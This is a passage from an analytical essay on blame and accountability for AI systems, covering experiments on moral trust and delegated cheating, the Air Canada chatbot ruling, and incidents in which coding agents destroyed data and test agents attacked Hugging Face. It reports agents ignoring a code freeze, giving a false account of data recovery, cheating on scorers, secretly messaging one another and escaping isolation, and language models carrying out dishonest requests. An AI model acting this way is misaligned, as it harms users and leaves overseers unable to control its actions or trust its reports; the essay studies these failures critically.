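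In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had 428 people act as drone operators in a simulation. In one scenario, toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory, and the operator had thirty seconds to choose where to land a drone carrying gas masks. One location might offer an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, another a 51 per cent chance of saving 87, and a third a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. In the other scenario, the operator chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, and the numbers referred to people who might die. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI system. For some participants, the expert or AI system gave advice, while for others it made a decision that they could veto.

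Participants considered the AI more capable than the human expert but less morally trustworthy. They accepted its advice and decisions more often, yet held it less responsible and assigned part of the responsibility to its programmers and sellers instead.

Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected people to rely less on the AI, partly because they would consider a human expert more responsible. The result better fits Ryan's distinction between trust and reliance, since people may rely on a machine because they think it is good at the task, without thinking it is accountable. If this is true of clinicians, a company doesn't have to make its planner seem accountable to get them to follow it, and a hospital can't expect them to be careful just because they know it isn't accountable.

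We cannot tell from the experiment whether people relied on the AI wisely. Neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice, so someone who accepted every recommendation without thinking would have made no obvious mistake. Half of the recommendations were for the option most likely to succeed, and the other half were for the one with the best expected result. In the gas mask example, choosing the first location would save 28 people on average and choosing any of the others would save about 44, but the first offers the best chance of success.

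The measure of moral trust is also weak because participants could mark a question as not fitting the AI, and the score averaged only the questions they answered. Someone who thought most moral terms don't apply to a machine could still give it a high score on the one or two that did. The result may also depend on the task, which looks like a calculation. In other experiments, people were averse to taking moral advice from machines.

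### Shifting blame onto the machine

During the 2020 pandemic, only seven of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident physicians received priority doses of the vaccine. Many of the residents worked on the front line, yet the priority list included some administrators and people who worked remotely. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed the mistake on "very complex algorithms". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used stories based on this and similar incidents to study whether people are more likely to blame an AI system if they think it has a mind.

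In the first study, 180 people read three stories each and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8 per cent to the AI, 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 per cent to the company and 17 per cent to the government. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of perceived mind assigned, on average, about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and about 3 points less to the company.

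The shares of blame had to add up to 100 per cent, so if one party's share rose, another's had to fall. The company may therefore only appear to benefit when the AI seems to have a mind. Suppose someone blames the AI, the programmer, the company and the government with strengths of 1, 4, 4 and 1. The company's share is then 4/10, or 40 per cent. If her blame for the AI rises to 3 and she blames the others as much as before, the company's share falls to 4/12, or 33 per cent. This may partly explain why Lima and colleagues, who asked for a separate rating for each party, did not find that blaming the system reduced blame for the developer.

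Joo also used separate ratings in a second study, with 163 people. Some read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall thirty-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Others read the same story about a system without a name or hobbies. From this and a third study, Joo concludes that people are more likely to blame an AI if they perceive a mind in it, and warns that organisations could use AI as a scapegoat. Joo is more tentative about whether the company escapes blame. All the data come from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so people who now talk to chatbots every day might react differently to Tay.

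*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people blamed a humanlike robot for a failed task more than they blamed a machine-like one. In another, they gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the outcome. An apologetic planner might therefore attract more blame than an otherwise identical one that doesn't apologise.

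Most of these studies asked people to judge others, but Joo mentions research in which people shared a decision with an AI. They tended to take responsibility when the outcome was good and assign it to the AI when it was bad. Their position is closer to that of a clinician who approves a planner's advice. She already has a motive to hold the planner responsible for its errors, and if the hospital calls it accountable, she also has an excuse for doing so.

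### Delegation and dishonesty

People may be more willing to do wrong if they can blame a machine afterwards. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people reported ten rolls of a die and earned one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

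In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some told the program which number to report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of examples for it to learn from, and the rest turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who turned the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and the results were very similar to those of the first study.

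Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheated more when they could more easily avoid facing what they were asking for. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one, whereas someone who turns the dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. This would explain why the dial led to more cheating than the rules, but not why people who wrote rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

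The percentages also exaggerate the dial's effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed rate. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest participants.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear evidence that they asked machines for more. In a further study, people reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax for the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85 per cent. So handing the task to a machine made much less difference than being able to give the machine a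 vague goal.

The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent of them in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax task. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

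Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders to the instructions. In the dice game, three of the four models still usually cheated after a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. They mostly stopped only when the user's instructions ended by explicitly forbidding them to misreport the rolls. A norm-responsive agent would not have needed the prohibition, since the general norm already covered the case.

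Minimal accountability could therefore make delegation more honest in two ways. An agent that responded to norms might refuse to cheat, as many of the human agents did. An agent that gave an account of its conduct could report that its user had set the dial to profit, which would make it harder for the user to claim ignorance. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people. But users who believe the agent alone will answer for the result may find it easier to ask for something dishonest. The experiments did not test this, because they did not vary who would have to justify the reports.

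Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found an improvement in a game in which a group has to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid the risk of a shared loss. This may be because people who delegate have to settle on a plan before the game starts, when they are less tempted to let others pay. The same paper cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person.

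*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* looked at the people on the other side of the exchange. They were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as towards someone whose decisions had been handed to the model at random. The averages on the study's generosity index were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

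### The clinician who checks

A hospital that uses a treatment planner usually has a clinician check its plans. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly or to miss problems the machine hasn't flagged. Lima and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trust the accompanying explanations too much. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention a finding that the more responsible people feel for an algorithm's outcome, the less likely they are to use it. Feeling answerable for the result might also make a clinician check more carefully, but this finding doesn't show that people catch more of the algorithm's errors.

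An example with invented figures illustrates what could be at stake. Suppose a planner gets 50 of every 1,000 plans wrong. A clinician who feels answerable for the plans catches 60 per cent of the errors, which leaves 20 wrong plans. Another clinician, who thinks the planner is accountable for its own errors, catches only 40 per cent, which leaves 30. With the second clinician, 50 per cent more errors reach patients.

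This effect could outweigh a real improvement in the planner. Suppose engineers give it the ability to correct itself, which reduces its errors from 50 to 40 per 1,000 plans, and the hospital announces that the planner is now accountable. If the announcement lowers the share of errors that clinicians catch from 60 to 40 per cent, they will miss 24 wrong plans per 1,000 instead of 20. Tests of the planner alone would show that it had become more reliable, but patients would be worse off. To keep the number of missed errors at 20, engineers would have to cut the planner's original error rate by a third, to about 33 per 1,000.

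As with confessions, Dorsch and Deroy could reply that the joint reliability of the planner and the clinician is what matters. But here that reliability would depend partly on whom the clinician expects to answer for the plan, so Dorsch and Deroy have a further reason to be careful with moral language about machines.

More checking can also introduce errors. Research that Cranefield and Oren cite suggests that feeling answerable can make a clinician overcautious, in which case she might also change plans that were right. In the example, the clinician who feels answerable catches ten more errors per 1,000 plans than the other. If she also spoils ten more of the 950 correct plans, about 1 per cent, the advantage disappears.

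None of the experiments described here measured every step from what people call a system, to who they think should answer for it, to how carefully they check its work, to the errors that remain. Joo's experiments suggest that people are more likely to blame a system described as if it were a person. But Lima and colleagues found that telling participants a system had learned its priorities without explicit rules from its developer barely changed how much control they thought the developer had. A single word like "accountable" might have just as little effect, especially on clinicians who use the planner every day.

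A hospital could measure the chain directly by having clinicians check the same set of plans, some with known errors. It could tell half the clinicians that the planner was accountable for its advice and the other half that it was a tool. Within each half, it would tell only some clinicians that they would have to explain their decisions. The hospital would then count the errors the clinicians caught and the correct plans they wrongly changed.

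Each group would need to see about 95 errors for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catching 60 and 40 per cent of them. If 5 per cent of plans contained errors, each group would need to check about 1,900 plans, and more if some clinicians were much more careful than others. The hospital could plant errors more often to save time, but clinicians who kept finding them might become more alert than they are in ordinary work. If clinicians who expected to explain their decisions caught as many errors when the planner was called accountable as when it wasn't, and spoiled no more correct plans, the hospital could call it accountable without making their checks worse.

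## What happens when an AI system is blamed for real harm

When an AI system causes harm outside an experiment, someone has to pay, apologise or change something. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares and relied on its answer, but the airline would not honour it. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". According to Business Law Today, the airline also told him that it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

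In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the passage of the ruling that appears on Barry Sookman's blog, the tribunal sums up this argument as a claim that the chatbot is a separate legal entity, and calls it "a remarkable submission". People often report that the airline itself described the chatbot that way. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that Moffatt received C$812.

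Moffatt would probably have won even if the chatbot had been as accountable as a human clerk, because an employer is generally liable for careless statements its employees make at work. To avoid liability, Air Canada would have needed a law that treated the chatbot as an independent business, and Moffatt would then have had to collect his money from the chatbot.

Before Moffatt sued, Air Canada promised to update the chatbot. Updating is the mildest of the three forms of censure that Floridi and Sanders propose, and they equate it with maintenance. The airline could promise the update without deciding who was accountable, but Moffatt got his money only because the tribunal found the airline accountable.

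### Coding agents that destroyed data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was nine days into a trial of Replit's coding agent. Medsker and Virmani recount that he had declared a freeze on code changes and told the agent not to touch the live data. The agent nevertheless wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also made up more than 4,000 user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him restoring an earlier version would not work. He then recovered the data himself.

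The agent admitted to a "catastrophic error in judgment", so it outwardly did much of what the account-giving sense of accountability requires. But its account was false on what mattered most to Lemkin, whether the data could be recovered, and a user who believed it would have given up on the data. Medsker and Virmani write that the agent lied, though it may only have produced a plausible guess about a system it had no information about. They recommend relying on logs that record each action as it happens, because a system that has caused harm can also make up an explanation.

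Replit's chief executive apologised. The company separated live data from data used in development, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit what the agent can do, whatever it is disposed to do. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. If he had been able to revoke the agent's permission to change live data, he could have enforced the freeze. Replit would have needed the same measures even if it had called the agent accountable.

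Amazon responded differently to a similar failure in December 2025. According to Medsker and Virmani, who rely on secondary reports, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended that rule to decisions by an AI agent.

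Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as an example of what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Johnson worries that people will blame machines instead of the humans behind them, but a company can also blame the human nearest to the failure. Calling Kiro accountable might have helped the engineer a little, but asking why Amazon let an agent delete a live system without a second person's approval would have helped more.

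### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a series of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, under weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

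Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of those agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check how they found it, so they kept looking for a way around the check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

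The agents' written reasoning is evidence about whether they were norm-responsive. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it. Another stopped because its instructions covered a practice target, not a real company. A different agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

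Liu and colleagues found that small models could avoid a stereotype without being able to identify it. Many of these agents instead identified a norm and then broke it, so in this case, at least, they were not norm-responsive.

The model's share of the fault is hard to determine. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise its infrastructure during these tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests. The agents were the source of the harm in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but OpenAI chose the conditions that made it much more likely.

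### What OpenAI did to the models

An internal research model did most of the damage. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". This is closest to Floridi and Sanders's second form of censure, moving an agent to a disconnected part of the network. It was stricter because the model stopped running altogether, but less severe than deletion because OpenAI could presumably decrypt the model and run it again.

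GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack and stayed in use. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to help read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warn that the agents were often unreliable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this work. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

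OpenAI seems to have acted more like an engineer than a court. An engineer might well put away a dangerous tool and keep using a safer one, but a court would not normally ask one of the accused to summarise the evidence.

Locking the main model away also made it harder to find out what had happened. The investigators could not question it or run new tests on it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. So a measure that counts as censure for Floridi and Sanders hindered accountability in the sense of giving an account of what happened.

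It is also unclear what OpenAI could have censured. Each agent was a single run of a model, and many agents ran on the same model. An agent that refused to take part may have had the same weights as one that attacked, and if so, locking up the model treated them alike. Many of the runs had ended by 12 July, more than a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Nobody could have found those agents and taken something away from them, as the designation sense requires.

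A threat to individual agents might not have worked anyway. Cranefield and Oren's rational agent avoids penalties that count against its own goals. But some agents in the attack risked failing their own tasks to join experiments whose results might help the group, often because they believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing.

OpenAI tried to correct the behaviour in later models. It expanded its use of graders that score how a model completes a task as well as whether it does. These reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, for asking what to do, or for stopping. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If these changes work, they will satisfy the lenient reading of the correction sense, but the model that did most of the damage will not have corrected anything.

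OpenAI also paused some of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards. It said the cost and the delay to its research were significant. Unlike the model, the company could lose something from a sanction, though in this case it had imposed the losses on itself.

### Who answered for it

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July had not understood how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)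 says the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access. They spent six days at its offices, answered seven agreed questions about a limited period, and let it remove non-public information. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They acknowledge knowing that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent. Others noted that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate.

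A forum that an actor can invite or exclude is weak by Kun's standards because it cannot impose a sanction, as a court can. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September on the ground that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The court would have to address any such order to the company, because an order works only on someone who can be punished for ignoring it.

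California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, the L.A. Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

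*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, including cases in which agents took data from Australian government websites. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to the state. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

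It is not clear how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company.

OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". An attack that no human directed can still be foreseeable, as California claims this one was. A dog owner who knew that the gate was broken is responsible if the dog gets out and bites the postman, even though nobody directed it to. In its August account, OpenAI conceded that the incident should never have occurred and did not use the agents' autonomy as an excuse. Other officials have also treated the model as the company's tool. Iowa Attorney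 General Brenna Bird complained that OpenAI had "let its powerful tool infiltrate" other networks.

Someone who blamed only the agents would overlook how OpenAI responded, as a later incident shows. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. In August the company had written that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was that severe, OpenAI's staff or systems failed to meet the company's own standard, and blaming the agent would not have corrected that failure.

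### What blame and praise are good for

People who blame someone usually want several things, such as compensation, an explanation, an acknowledgement that they were wronged, or a change that protects others. Blaming someone is also a way to tell everyone else that the conduct was unacceptable. People could lose these benefits if they stopped pursuing them after learning that a machine had caused the harm.

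In the cases described here, companies could supply most of them. Moffatt got compensation from Air Canada, and Lemkin got an apology and better safeguards from Replit. After the attack on Hugging Face, much of the explanation came from the agents' records, but people had to find and interpret them. None of this required anyone to have intended the harm, since we also blame people for carelessness.

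The difficult cases are those in which everyone took reasonable care and a machine still caused harm nobody could have foreseen. An insurer could compensate the victim, and an engineer could explain what happened. But she would have nobody to resent, and if Véliz is right, the machine could not understand what it had done to her. This is a real loss, though people already suffer it when a storm destroys their home. A designated AI system would give her a name to put in a complaint, but I doubt this would comfort her much.

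Praise raises a similar problem. One LessWrong reader asked for the names of the agents that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour and remember them. The same reader thanked an agent for vetoing a plan to email a dataset's owner to get access, but noted that this agent had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded malicious data. Praise also cannot reach an agent whose run has ended.

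Praise could still affect later models, since they may learn from what people write about earlier ones. The reader suggested training a model on the investigators' report, with and without a passage honouring an agent that refused, to see whether the passage made refusal more likely. Another reader feared that locking away the main model set a bad example, because future systems might learn to avoid getting caught. A third thought such stories would have a negligible effect. The experiment would directly test the forward-looking accounts of Vargas and McGeer, which justify praise and blame by their effects. On those accounts, there would be no reason to honour an agent if doing so changed nothing.

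### Autonomy as a legal defence

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep responsibility with people and companies. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a case like Moffatt's, the law would rule out the argument that the chatbot alone was to blame. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, the dispute would shift to what the company could have foreseen.

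Some states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and declare AI systems non-sentient. The Idaho and Utah laws prevent courts from treating a chatbot as a legal person with its own liabilities. States can still make companies pay for harm their AI systems cause, without deciding whether those systems can feel.

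Neither kind of law helps a victim prove what went wrong. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, which Medsker and Virmani regard as part of a wider retreat from regulation. They point out that Moffatt succeeded because he had suffered a definite loss with a simple cause and could take his claim to a suitable tribunal. Someone harmed by several interacting agents may have none of these advantages.

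### Legal duties and rights for AI

In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights. They want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, because they worry that agents too loyal to their users would break it when told to. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models usually cheated on request. Criminal and civil duties normally apply to persons, so it is not entirely clear what it means for a program to break the law. If the law treated the program as having duties, courts and developers would have a standard to measure it against.

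The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that a duty is not enough by itself, because some of them recognised that they probably lacked permission and carried on anyway. A legal duty would have made a difference only if OpenAI had trained them to comply with it, or if the duty had given OpenAI a stronger reason to train them that way. Dorsch and Deroy could fairly reply that a law-following agent is, by definition, one that reliably follows the law.

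Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would also give some AI systems rights. "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024) considers advanced systems whose goals conflict with ours. If people can shut down or alter such a system at will, it has a reason to strike first, and people who know this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give both sides something to gain from peace.

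Suppose, to use my own figures, that each round of trade is worth 3 to the system, while an attack would bring it 10 once and nothing afterwards. If q is the chance that trade continues after each round, then trading is worth 3/(1 − q) on average, which is more than 10 if q is above 0.7. The argument depends on the system lasting long enough to benefit from future trade and believing that people will keep their promises. An agent that exists for a single test has a q of almost zero, so rights of this kind would have given the agents that attacked Hugging Face little reason not to. Salib and Goldstein are writing about more capable and longer-lived systems.

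Under their proposal, an AI system would own property that a court could take. This brings back the objection that companies would use its legal status to protect themselves. Suppose Air Canada had been able to register its chatbot as a legal person with C$100 in its account. Moffatt would have won his case against the chatbot but collected only C$100, leaving C$712 unpaid. The objection is weaker against O'Keefe and colleagues, because an agent with duties but no property cannot pay anyone, so a court would have strong reason to make the company pay.

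None of the companies described here managed to shift liability onto a machine. This is only weak evidence against the objection, since no law had given their systems a legal status that the companies could use to avoid liability, and we hear less about victims who gave up. A legislature could make an AI system liable in addition to the company, and require the company to insure it. Moffatt collected the full C$812 without such a law, so legal status for the chatbot would have helped him only if Air Canada had been bankrupt or impossible to find. That status might be worth having for AI agents whose operators hide.

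*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that for the law to work, those it governs must respond to penalties. People do so partly because they can suffer, and because they value their time, their freedom and their position at work. The paper calls an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". It argues that ethics sinks result from how people design a system and the institution around it, so institutions can use AI without creating them. It says people should regard any institution that allows one as plainly negligent. By that standard, if Air Canada registered a chatbot with only C$100 in assets, it would have to answer for doing so.
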